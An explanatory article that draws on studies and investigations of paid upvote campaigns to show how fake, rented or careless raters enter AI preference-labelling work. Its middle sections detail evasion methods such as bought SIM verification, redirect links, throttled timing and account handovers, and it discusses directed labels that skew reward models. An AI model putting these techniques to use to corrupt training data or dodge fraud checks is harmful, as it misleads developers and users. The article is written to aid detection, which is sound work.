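# What paid upvote campaigns teach about detecting fake raters in AI preference data

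## What are fake upvotes, and what would a fake preference label be?

A fake upvote is a like, vote or similar mark of approval that someone gives on a website for money or under a false identity, rather than because they approve. A preference label records which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged to be best. AI companies pay people, known as raters, to supply these labels in bulk for training chatbots. Some raters take the money without judging the answers, or judge them under someone else's name.

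Upvotes and preference labels are both reports of opinion that a computer system combines with thousands of others. A single upvote or label seldom shows whether the person meant it.

### One upvote, from buyer to website

*Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), a study of two large Chinese job sites, describes three parties to a paid campaign. A customer wants the appearance of popular support, an agent organises the work, and workers carry it out. The customer pays the agent, who splits the campaign into small tasks for the workers. Each worker completes a task and sends back proof, such as a screenshot or a link. The agent forwards the proof to the customer and pays the workers once the customer is satisfied. On a big job site, the agent only runs the website, and both Chinese sites kept 20% of the money for doing so.

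A job of this kind is a microtask campaign, in which many workers on a crowdwork site each complete the job once for a small payment. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (Héder, 2018) catalogues a year of such jobs on microworkers.com and reprints an order for Facebook likes. The client wanted 100 workers at 15 cents each, and a worker needed 50 Facebook friends to qualify. Each worker opened the client's page, clicked the Like button, submitted the address of their public Facebook profile, and received a seven-character code to prove they had done the job. With the site's 10% fee, the order cost $16.50.

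Facebook had no part in this deal. Its systems registered up to 100 more likes, and a visitor to the page would take the new total as approval from people who had seen the content and liked it. Héder describes the workers as "paid to lie". Upvotes on the discussion site Reddit were even cheaper, at about seven cents each.

### Whose accounts cast the votes

A hundred fake likes sometimes come from one person with a hundred invented identities. Sybil accounts are accounts that look like different people but that one person or group controls. A buyer can order them ready-made. Another client in Héder's catalogue offered 16 cents apiece for 230 new Gmail accounts, passwords included. If one client then logs in to all 230, a website can look for links between the accounts, because the logins may share a network location or a browser fingerprint, the technical details by which a site can recognise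 a particular browser.

The order for Facebook likes instead asked for hired accounts, which belong to real people who are paid to follow instructions. The client never logs in to them. The workers sit in different places, use different devices and have their own friends and histories. An upvote campaign may therefore involve no Sybil accounts, in which case even a perfect detector of Sybil accounts would flag none of its votes.

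Wang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the assumption, built into many defences, that real people will not carry out the abuse in large numbers. Websites use puzzles that are hard for software to solve, and they flag near-instant replies or sudden bursts of activity. The assumption fails when a crowdwork site supplies real people to carry out the abuse.

Paid rating work also has rented accounts, in which one person passes the identity check and someone else does the work. There is a market for these accounts.

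### One preference label, from prompt to chatbot

A preference label begins with a prompt, the text that a user types to a chatbot. Suppose the user wants help with a letter of condolence. The chatbot writes two drafts, A and B, and a rater reads both and chooses A. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a version of this work at OpenAI. Contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers.

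Only a short record of the comparison remains. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and Z is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise.

People cannot judge every answer that a chatbot produces in training, so developers commonly train a second model to predict what they would choose. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the answer's score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

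P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Under the model, about 73 out of 100 raters would choose A. Equal scores give one half. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result.

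Training uses the same formula to work out scores from known choices. The training software adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, a label for A widens the gap between the drafts' scores a little, while a label for B narrows it by more, because the reward model had given B only a 27% chance. With enough labels, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

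The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs.

A bought like immediately raises a public counter. A fake label is instead combined with other raters' labels to train a reward model, and it reaches users, if at all, as a slight change in what the chatbot tends to write. Liu and colleagues point out that the finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's effort. A company would therefore struggle to trace a bad answer back to the rater who helped cause it.

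### Checking a judgment that has no right answer

Companies that buy labels check them in two standard ways. The first is the gold question, a test item with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work so that raters don't know which item is the test. It might pair a correct sum with an incorrect one. The second is the overlap item, which the company gives to several raters to compare their answers.

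Both come from older kinds of labelling, in which each item has a true label, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Liu and colleagues stress that a preference item typically has no true label, since two attentive people may legitimately like different answers. In the condolence letter example, if each careful rater has a 73% chance of choosing A, two of them working independently agree only about 61% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 for both choosing A, plus 0.27 × 0.27 for both choosing B). Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. That gap of 11 percentage points gives a company little evidence for telling careful raters from random ones if it has only a few overlap items per rater.

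Liu and colleagues model each rater as either paying attention to an item, and choosing A with the probability found among people in general, or not paying attention, and choosing by coin toss. They blame exhaustion and lack of expertise for much poor labelling, and do not assume bad intentions. They also cite several studies reporting noise above 20% in many preference datasets. That figure is not a rate of fraud, because tired or inexpert raters can also produce noisy labels.

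### Three questions inside the word "fake"

The word "fake" runs together three questions:

- Whose account is it?
- Is the judgment independent, or did it come from somewhere else (or from nowhere)?
- Does the person aim at a particular outcome?

The answers can vary separately, and the combinations below are the ones that matter most.

| Account | Judgment | Aimed at an outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
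| Rater's own | Rater's own | No | A rater reads both drafts and picks the kinder one |
| Rater's own | None | No | A rater picks the left-hand answer forty times to finish a batch |
| Rater's own | A chatbot's | No | A rater pastes both drafts into a chatbot and copies its choice |
| Rented | The actual worker's, with care | No | A teacher works conscientiously under a cousin's name |
| Several, with one person behind them | One judgment, counted several times | No | A rater labels the same item from four accounts for four payments |
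| Worker's own | A paying client's | Yes | A worker likes a page for 15 cents |
| Several, with one person behind them | The controller's | Yes | A contestant votes for their own video from 230 bought accounts |
| Voter's own | Voter's own | Yes | A fan votes for a favourite singer and hopes the singer wins |

A fake label is one that is not the independent judgment of the person whose name is on it. By that definition the teacher's labels are fake, even though they may be excellent. The company is wrong about the country, native language and qualifications of the person who gave them. Checking the labels would not expose the teacher, but checking who is at the keyboard might. The bored rater is the opposite case and would pass any identity check. The fan in the last row wants a particular result but is not faking anything, so wanting a result cannot by itself make a label fake.

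A fake preference label can be careless or directed. A rater gives a careless label with little or no attention and no aim beyond the pay. Someone chooses a directed label to push the result towards a particular outcome, for instance by always favouring answers that recommend a certain product. Directed labels don't require a buyer. Liu and colleagues describe a theoretical model, by Hao and Duan, in which raters misreport their preferences to pull the company's totals towards their own interests.

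Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a retail expert who secretly used chatbots in her job writing requests that an AI model would fail. As the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. She was writing prompts rather than comparing answers, but a rater under the same pressure could use the same tools.

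### Where human ratings enter training in 2026

Developers now use preference labels alongside other training methods and data. For some tasks an automatic check is better. For example, a computer can run code to see whether it works. In AI feedback, a model compares the answers in place of a person. Developers also train on text that other models have written. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists three of the company's earlier models as sources of such material, alongside data that vendors and experienced professionals created.

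The use of expert-written marking criteria, or rubrics, has grown fastest where no automatic check exists. No program can establish that a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay professionals to specify what a good one must contain. According to Dzieza, some people write the rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to mark a chatbot's answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that supplies such labour, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. A rubric leaves less room for a rater's taste, but the rater can still apply it carelessly or have a chatbot apply it.

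AI developers also still use plain human preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks for which the company engages workers through data platforms. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later training of its Gemini 3 Pro family. The OpenAI project that Cox describes employs hundreds of contractors, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree).

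It is harder to tell how much these labels matter, because neither the OpenAI summary nor the Google one gives a number of labels or raters. They are most likely to be used where quality is a matter of taste. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for business customers, recommends the method for subjective preferences "that are hard to define" in other ways. Preferences about tone, warmth and tact are of this kind, and fake labels about these qualities are the hardest to prove wrong.

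### From upvotes to labels

There is more public evidence about fake upvotes than about fake preference labels. Clients posted their orders for upvotes on open job boards, where a researcher could copy the prices and instructions. Rating work goes on under code names and confidentiality agreements, and Dzieza found that workers often did not know which company they were working for. Anyone trying to detect fake raters therefore has good reason to borrow from the upvote studies.

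The client who ordered 100 likes paid strangers to mislead Facebook, whereas a rater who clicks at random misleads the company that is paying for the work, directly or through a supplier. That rater usually has no client ordering fake labels, no written instructions for faking them and no deadline for reaching a target number. Which signs of a paid upvote campaign would still appear in the rater's work, and which existed only because somebody had to organise a hundred strangers?

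## How do paid microtask campaigns create accounts, coordinate and hide?

A client who wants many strangers to like the same page has to tell them which page. Héder collected such orders on microworkers.com from 22 February 2016 to 21 February 2017, visiting the site several times a day and sorting the campaigns by target website and requested activity.

Héder counted 7,426 campaigns with 1,856,316 tasks. Promotional tasks, such as likes, comments, searches and sign-ups, made up 89.7% of the total. Héder left app installations out of that share because their purpose was often unclear, although many looked promotional too. The journal version of the study puts the clients' combined budget at $208,466 before fees. More than half of the tasks paid between 5 and 10 cents.

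Clients ordered 77,104 Reddit upvotes for $5,434 across 539 campaigns, an average of about 143 upvotes and $10 per campaign. Héder thought a few hundred bought upvotes could have a substantial effect in one of Reddit's smaller forums. Even the largest campaigns for likes, at about 7,400 tasks, would hardly matter to a celebrity.

These totals count the work clients requested, some of which may never have been done. On Zhubajie, the larger of the two Chinese job sites that Wang and colleagues studied, workers submitted entries for only 36% of the tasks. Héder also categorized the campaigns without a second person checking, but this is a minor weakness because most orders named the target website in the title and listed the steps. A bigger weakness is that the totals leave out some campaigns, including all the invite-only ones and any that opened and closed between two visits.

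For *Bad Job* (2021), Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission scraped the open campaigns on Microworkers and two smaller sites, JobBoy and Minijobz, every day for a month in early 2020. They found 2,609 campaigns, with jobs that ranged from liking posts to marking emails as "not spam". Workers completed at least 93,000 tasks in that month and earned about $13,000. The researchers left out four similar sites that had measures against scraping.

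### Getting hold of accounts

Some clients bought accounts. One of the largest orders was for 2,290 YouTube accounts at 10 cents each, or about $252 with the site's fee. Workers opened each account, confirmed the email address, logged in to activate it and gave the client the username and password. The client refused to pay for any account that needed phone verification. Another client, who ordered 230 Gmail accounts, required workers to use an American name from a fake-name website, upload a good profile picture and hand over the recovery address, which the client planned to change.

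Real workers create the accounts separately and then hand them over to one client, whose control of them all makes them Sybil accounts. Héder points out that methods for finding fake accounts typically work only when one person created the whole set. The client can remove other giveaways by ordering original profile pictures and spreading the sign-ups over time.

Workers do not always hand over the accounts they create in sign-up jobs. The four largest sign-up jobs Héder saw, with between 7,648 and 21,388 tasks each, sent workers to two sellers of website traffic and a polling site, which all seemed to be recruiting workers for themselves. On Zhubajie, account registration made up 39% of the campaigns, and Wang and colleagues found that customers mostly wanted to make new websites and online games look busy.

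Other clients hired workers to use accounts they already had, and required those accounts to meet certain conditions. One Twitter client wanted at least 100 followers, and twice as many followers as accounts followed. Most of the last 20 posts had to be in English, and at least eight had to be natural-sounding posts that the worker had written, with no links. On Warrior Forum, a discussion site for internet marketers, a client wanted 30 comments from accounts that were very active or at least two months old. The whole order cost $3.30, and a typical post on the forum drew about ten replies.

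Rules like these get a client accounts with a history, but they seem to be unusual. Yeung and colleagues found 1,275 engagement campaigns, meaning orders for likes, shares and similar activity, and fewer than 5% of them set any requirement for the worker's account. Most clients who advertised openly in 2020 would apparently have accepted likes from new accounts with no history.

Campaigns' account requirements can also expose workers. In *Crowdturfers, Campaigns, and Social Media*, Lee, Tamilarasan and Caverlee (2013) identified 2,864 workers' accounts from 65 Twitter campaigns on three job sites. They searched Twitter for the links that workers had to post and listed the followers of the accounts that workers had to follow. Among the workers' accounts, 0.39% of all possible follower links existed, compared with about 0.00008% across Twitter. The figure was 2.8% among the 187 accounts that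 had worked on three or more campaigns. The researchers suggest that workers followed one another partly to qualify for jobs with a minimum number of followers. People with a shared hobby also follow one another, so a tight cluster justifies a closer look but doesn't prove paid work.

A single worker may control many accounts. Wang and colleagues matched 5,364 workers on Zhubajie to 14,151 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. The top 1% of these workers each controlled at least 100 accounts.

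Workers also misled clients by holding several accounts on the job site itself. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they ran their own advertising campaigns. In one campaign, they allowed one entry per worker account and put the instructions on a server they controlled. Entries came from 204 worker accounts, but only 99 internet addresses had opened the instructions. The researchers inferred from such gaps that some people had read the instructions once and then submitted entries from several accounts. Workers sharing an internet connection could also explain part of the gap.

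### What an account costs now

Héder's YouTube client could still avoid phone checks, but most large websites now require new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers get round this with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers and receive the codes for buyers. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied what these sellers charge. Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index publishes the prices daily.

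The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025. A verification cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attributed the higher prices to the price of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also varied by website, with worldwide averages of 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

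Prices sometimes rose with demand. In the 30 days before a national election, WhatsApp verifications in that country cost 15% more on average, and Telegram verifications cost 12% more. Both apps show a user's phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The researchers found no increase for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can easily be used in another.

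A buyer who pays 10 cents in 2025 gets one text-message code for X and still has to create the account. In 2016, a client paid the same amount for a working YouTube account that a person had set up, so the 2025 figures are not the current price of Héder's accounts.

The code may not work either. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. A virtual number often carries data that identify the business provider behind it, and many websites block such numbers, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks much like any other customer's. Websites can also check more than the number. WhatsApp said in a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post that it uses "technical and behavioral signals".

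Likes bought in bulk cost far less than likes from individually hired workers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* page cites research by a NATO centre in which €10 bought 10,000 likes, or about a tenth of a cent each. The clients in Héder's study offered an average of about 11 cents for a like or upvote. At that price difference, hiring people individually makes sense mainly where a website would filter out the cheaper likes.

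### Directing the workers

In a basic campaign, every worker gets the same instructions, and the client sets the number of workers in advance. One entrant in a contest to win a couples' trip ordered 1,703 votes for a video at 12 cents each. Workers had to click the heart below the video and then report how many votes it had. The total rose with every vote, so a worker who had not visited the page would have struggled to guess it.

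Clients also decide who writes the comments. One client offered 30 cents for three original YouTube comments that each included a certain person's name and the word "Florida". Another paid 12 cents for pasting in three supplied comments. The largest comment campaign had 21,140 tasks of three comments each, or more than 63,000 comments. Repeated wording in comments like these is easy to search for. An upvote contains no words, so the target site has only the account, the time and the item that received the vote.

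The proof that workers submit is a better record because it identifies the accounts that took part in a finished campaign. On Zhubajie these submissions were public, and Wang and colleagues used them to match workers to Weibo accounts.

Clients can also use proof to decide which work to pay for. When Wang and colleagues ran their own campaigns, they followed the site's usual terms and rejected any post that a spam filter deleted within 24 hours. Under such terms, workers earn money only for posts that get past the filters.

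Paid campaigns can deliver very quickly. In the same test campaigns, more than 80% of the entries for Weibo and for discussion forums arrived within an hour. Lee, Webb and Ge (2014), in *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces*, saw similar speed on Fiverr, where sellers offer a finished package and buyers don't have to organise workers. They set up five Twitter accounts with one post each and spent $5 on followers for each. More than 45,000 followers arrived. Four of the sellers delivered within six hours and the fifth within two days.

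Thousands of new followers on a nearly empty account are a very clear sign that someone bought them. Two months later, Twitter had suspended only 24.6% of those followers. It may have suspected more, but the buyer still had most of them.

One client may place hundreds of orders. In the month that Yeung and colleagues observed, a single employer posted 1,033 of the 2,382 campaigns on Microworkers, or 43%. Many of these were near-copies with different search terms, and they typically promoted an online cheque-writing service. This client's habits therefore strongly affect the percentages from 2020, possibly including the low share of engagement campaigns with account rules. Lee, Tamilarasan and Caverlee had found a similar imbalance in 2012 among the 144 clients whose profiles they collected. The busiest had posted 4,137 campaigns, while the median client had posted seven.

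### Covering the tracks

Track covering means making paid activity look spontaneous, or removing the evidence that somebody ordered it. The simplest method is to keep the order private. The site Microworkers let clients invite chosen workers into "hire groups" and give each worker different details from a spreadsheet. The company that runs the site could see all of these campaigns, but outsiders usually could not, and Héder could not estimate how many there were.

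Some clients and workers avoid job sites and meet in private chat groups. Wang and colleagues observed 14 such groups in China in 2011. The groups had only about 2,000 members in total, and most of their messages were idle chatter. The researchers concluded that the groups were much less successful than the big job sites. But they had found the groups through advertisements on popular forums, so they would have missed any group secretive enough not to advertise there.

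Clients can also hide the target of a public campaign behind a link. The order lists the pay and the general steps, and the worker follows a shortened web address to a page, controlled by the client, with the website, the search phrase or the comment to paste. The client can show different pages to different workers and take everything down when the campaign ends, after which only the client and the workers who took part know what it promoted. Héder calls this the rotator technique and found 501 campaigns, with 132,401 tasks, that used it to hide their target.

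Héder could not tell whether these clients wanted secrecy or just a convenient way to change the instructions. In the later study, Yeung and colleagues followed the links in each order every day and found 136 campaigns whose links led to changing pages. About two-thirds relied on three services that show advertisements and earn money when a visitor signs up for something. Those clients probably wanted commission and had no particular vote or comment to hide.

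Clients can also disguise the timing. Microworkers offered a feature called throttling, which capped how many tasks workers could complete in a given period. With a cap of ten an hour, 200 upvotes would take 20 hours. Héder describes throttling as a way to spread out account creation, but does not say how many campaigns used it.

Some clients specify how long a worker must stay on a page or keep software installed. One client offered 8 cents for searching Google for a person's name, clicking on marked results and remaining on the page for a minute. A search engine that measures the length of visits might count the click as real interest. Yeung and colleagues counted 859 campaigns with a minimum length of activity. Where clients gave a figure, it ranged from two seconds on a search result to more than four weeks with a web browser installed.

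The accounts may need some ordinary activity as cover. Lee, Tamilarasan and Caverlee looked at the ten messages that the most active workers in their study passed on most often. Nine sounded promotional, but the most repeated one wished peace and happiness to everyone on the planet. The researchers guessed that workers passed on such messages to look like regular users.

Some promotion campaigns look like app testing. One client offered 370 people 50 cents each to install a phone app, open it for 30 seconds and rate it. The order listed three, four or five stars as optional ratings, and told workers to put their "honest review" only in the box that the client would read. The app was already available to the public, and a developer would normally look for crashes before release. Héder does consider the innocent explanation that 370 different phones would make a useful compatibility test, but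 the campaign would also give the app a visible group of early users.

Other clients asked workers to search Amazon or eBay for a product, open one of a given set of results and copy down prices and specifications. A genuine researcher would have little need to collect the same price hundreds of times. Héder suspects that these clients really wanted the searches and page visits, and used the data as proof that workers had made them, but says there is no way to verify this.

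Requests for honesty don't reliably show what a client wants. Yeung and colleagues found that in 61% of the campaigns involving reviews, clients asked for honest reviews or used neutral wording. Some clients asked separately for both honest and positive feedback, and in 11% of the campaigns, clients told workers to send them complaints privately. Of the 183 campaigns for written reviews, six included an instruction to disclose the payment.

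### Who could see the traces

The table lists the most likely trace of each technique. "Job site" means the website where the client posts the order, and "target site" means the site that receives the votes, comments or accounts.

| Technique | Possible trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts made to order and handed over | A lasting change of location; sometimes one password for all | Target site |
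| Rules on age or followers | The rule in the order; workers who follow one another | Job site for the rule, target site for the links |
| Bought phone verification | A virtual number; nothing obvious with a physical SIM card | Target site, or nobody |
| Shared instruction sheet | Many accounts with the same target, search phrase or wording | Both sites |
| Fixed quota | A burst that stops when the order is full | Both sites |
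| Proof of completion | A list that links workers to their accounts | Client and job site |
| Invite-only campaign | The order and the list of invited workers | Job site |
| Private chat group | Messages between members | Nobody outside the group |
| Redirect link | A short link whose instructions have gone | Job site for the link, workers for the instructions |
| Tasks spread over time | The client's setting; an unusually even pace | Job site for the setting, target site for the pace |
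| Required time on page | Many visits that end just after the same minimum | Target site |
| Promotion posed as testing or data collection | Hundreds of people repeating work that a few could do | Job site |

Researchers have directly observed several of these traces, including the fast bursts and the workers who follow one another. The even pace and the visits of similar length are inferred from the clients' instructions, and the researchers in these studies did not check for them on the target sites.

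Héder names two mistakes that could expose accounts after a handover. The first is a client telling all the workers to use the same password. Yeung and colleagues found that clients were still dictating passwords in 2020, when 18% of the 50 campaigns that bought accounts supplied one. A well-run website scrambles each account's stored password differently, so it would have to check for repeats at sign-up.

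The other slip is a change of location. A worker in Bangladesh might create an account that a client in the United States then takes over, so that it never again connects from Bangladesh. Someone who emigrates would show the same pattern, but two hundred accounts from a dozen countries all moving to one city within a week would be much harder to explain. Héder presents the change of location as a probable sign but did not test it. Buyers can also hide their location now, because the companies that run SIM farms route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin.

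When workers are paid to vote from their own accounts, the accounts never change hands and so show no signs of a transfer. If a client invites a hundred workers and spreads their votes over several days, the target site can see little that links the votes except the item they are for. The job site, however, has the order, the payments and the workers' names.

Yeung and colleagues suggest that job sites periodically inspect the campaigns and payments of their largest clients, and that other companies watch the job boards for orders aimed at them. Job sites have a financial reason not to inspect closely, since they take a fee on the work. Some have acted anyway, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known site of this kind, which enforced rules against paid manipulation. An earlier researcher had classed 41% of its tasks as spam-related in 2010, and Wang and colleagues found that 12%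 of its campaigns were paid manipulation in October 2011. The two counts used different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Wang and colleagues concluded that the work had moved to other American sites, where it made up between 70% and 95% of campaigns.

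## Who are the fake raters in AI training work, and how do they get in?

An account on an AI training site costs far more than the 10-cent YouTube accounts in Héder's catalogue. A seller on WhatsApp has asked $70 for an account on Outlier, a site where freelancers produce training data for AI models. The buyer hopes to earn wages with the account.

Outlier belongs to Scale AI, in which Meta holds a 49% stake. More than 900,000 freelancers use the site, and its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Much of the public evidence about the trade in such accounts comes from two investigations by journalists. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports Business Insider's findings and links the trade to the hiring of thousands of people to evaluate chatbot answers.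 AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how the non-profit's reporters went undercover as buyers and sellers.

### Why people rent accounts

Outlier sets pay based on what is usual in each country, so two people can earn very different amounts for similar work. The seller who wanted $70 said the account paid $35 an hour. A worker who rented such an account and kept 40% of the earnings would make $14 an hour, and the owner would make $21 without doing any of the work. Okeke (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out*, puts the pay for basic tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at $2 to $5 an hour. The seller's $35 was part of a sales pitch and may be inflated, but even at half that rate the worker would make $7 an hour, which is more than those tasks pay.

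Other people rent accounts because they cannot join under their own names. Okeke reports that Outlier's app rejects Nigerian phone numbers at registration, although the site has a little work for speakers of Yoruba and Hausa. Remotasks, Outlier's sister site, shut down in Kenya in March 2024, and CBS News reported that it locked all its Kenyan workers out of their accounts. Some projects take workers from only one country. According to Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects*, the supplier Handshake AI gave a suspended contractor a list of rules they might have broken, including a ban on working from outside the United States.

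Some of these closures are a response to fraud. Internal documents seen by Business Insider show that Scale AI tried to curb cheating by barring users in some countries from projects. Such a ban also shuts out honest workers, who then have a reason to borrow a foreign identity, so it may bring the account sellers new customers. AlgorithmWatch suggests something similar about Kenya, where many people had done the work and then lost legal access to it.

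Automated sign-up makes the trade in accounts practical. Companies such as Outlier want to grow quickly, so they use software to handle registration. An applicant gives personal and tax details, confirms a phone number and provides identification. Once an account passes these checks, sellers advertise it to new users as "ready to task."

Account sharing is older than AI rating and often involves no criminal seller. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study of people who work through online platforms, quotes participants who had borrowed an identity to get started. One was under 18 and worked in an elder brother's name. Another had a friend in the United States who "became the face of the profile" while the participant did all the work. In Venezuela, data work is common among relatives, friends and neighbours, according to *Where does AI come from?* (2025). An expert told AlgorithmWatch that people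 in South America may sell a valuable account to pay off a debt. Families can share accounts without advertising, so the Facebook groups that reporters can find probably show only part of the practice.

### What the undercover reporters saw

AlgorithmWatch's reporters followed a link in a Facebook ad to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. The person running it had a Kenyan phone number and offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Other ads offered accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

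One reporter joined the group as "Bartolome", with a Spanish surname and phone number. A man calling himself Felix soon asked for his personal details, because he wanted someone in Spain to open an Outlier account that Felix could use or perhaps sell. Felix started the registration while disguising his own location. Bartolome received a text message, and Outlier requested a photo of his ID. The reporters stopped there, so they never learned whether the registration would have succeeded.

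Felix said he obtained ten false accounts a day. The reporters had only his word for it, and he was trying to recruit a partner at the time. His request helps explain why these accounts are expensive. A SIM farm can sell a text-message code, but for the photo ID check Felix needed a willing person with a suitable document.

The reporters then tried to buy an account from another man, Rehan, for $70. After they paid, he asked for another $30 for software he said the account needed. They paid that too, but refused when he asked for $50 more, and they never received an account.

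The $70 price was suspicious. At $35 an hour, a buyer would have earned it back in two hours, and a seller who really had an account could have made far more by renting it out for a share of the wages. AlgorithmWatch's failed purchase is good evidence that sellers cheat buyers, but it is no evidence that Rehan had an account to sell.

Business Insider, as quoted by Briefly, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to "real and fake AI training accounts". After the journalists contacted Meta, the company removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. That count includes individual pieces of content, so the number of groups removed was smaller. The number of groups is also a poor guide to the number of accounts for sale. AlgorithmWatch saw different profiles post the same WhatsApp link in different Facebook groups, and some sellers, like Rehan, may have no accounts to sell.

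AlgorithmWatch's evidence shows that criminals use the groups, but it is too weak to support the conclusion that criminal networks are taking over the management of these accounts. Rehan took $100 and gave nothing in return, and another member of the group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish supermarket chain. The other people the reporters met may have just been looking for work.

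### Skilled workers on rented accounts

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian with an Outlier account who was looking for someone to do the work. They advertised the work for 40% of the earnings. A man in India replied by offering an Indian account for $25. The reporters also spoke to six people from Kenya, who all wanted the work.

One of them, Victor, said he could do tasks in mathematics, chemistry and biology. He showed Tudor a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before. He called 40% "not bad", although the Canadian owner gave him 50%. Another, Jonathan, specialised in mathematical problems and said he had been working on an Italian account until its project ended. He sent images showing dates, project names and the Italian internet address he connected through.

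These images are the best evidence in AlgorithmWatch's article that people do rater work on rented accounts. They are not proof, because a job applicant could borrow or edit a screenshot. But Victor and Jonathan, unlike Rehan, were not asking for money in advance. They would be paid only if they could do the work, so they had less reason to invent their experience.

Victor believed that Outlier suspended people mainly for poor work. He was applying for a job and wanted to sound reliable, but a worker in his position does have a reason to work carefully. If the site closes the account, he loses his income and the owner loses a share of it.

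However careful he is, his labels are fake in the same way as those of the teacher who works under a cousin's name. How much this matters depends on the task. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the rater is in Nairobi or Toronto. But if the task is to decide which of two condolence letters sounds more natural to Canadians, the company is paying for a Canadian's opinion and not getting it.

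### Teams with many accounts

Mugo, another of the Kenyans, offered Tudor a whole team. He said he managed workers who could handle mathematics, physics, chemistry and general AI accounts, but that he currently had none. Outlier had blocked all 40 of his accounts for fraud, and he did not know why.

The reporters did not see the 40 accounts or the notices that closed them. Mugo also said he was a project leader or coordinator at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because the company had left Kenya. His story is somewhat easier to believe than Felix's claim of ten accounts a day, because people who want work do not usually advertise their failures, but it also gave him a convenient explanation for having nothing to show.

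If Mugo did control 40 accounts in other people's names, they were Sybil accounts. The effect on the data would depend on how many people used them. If 40 people worked on one account each, the company would receive 40 people's judgments under the wrong names. But if four people ran ten accounts each, an item sent to all 40 accounts would get at most four independent opinions. The company might then take the accounts' agreement as strong confirmation that one answer was better, even though most of the labels were repeats.

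A person may also keep several accounts without ever labelling the same item twice. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes workers who keep extra accounts to use if a site suspends their first one.

Outlier seems to have become stricter. An American student in Germany who works for the site told AlgorithmWatch that it was banning many more people and investigating the Facebook groups. Ukoh's *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (June 2026) describes a mass suspension of Nigerian freelancers. TikTok users had posted guides to getting around the site's location restrictions, many new people signed up, and Outlier responded with stricter ID checks. Ukoh writes that the checks froze thousands of accounts, including those of people who had worked quietly for months, but gives no source for the number and no statement from the company.

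AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly. The company said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals", and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. The verification it described happens too early to catch someone who takes over an account later. The behavioural signals might, but the statement does not explain what they are. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's workers also have to submit ID documents and a video of their face. It adds that the privacy group noyb has complained to European regulators about these checks and other monitoring, and that Scale AI rejects the allegations.

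### Careless workers and spammers

People can also join in their own names and submit rubbish. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google. Experts in various subjects were supposed to do the work, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with what Scale internally called spam, including gibberish, false information and explanations written by a chatbot.

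Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid because the company could not catch them all. Some were removed but came back by disguising their location. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved work, said clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked the degrees. The manager also recalled that the department that assigned workers put "800 spammers" on their team, who then spammed all of its tasks.

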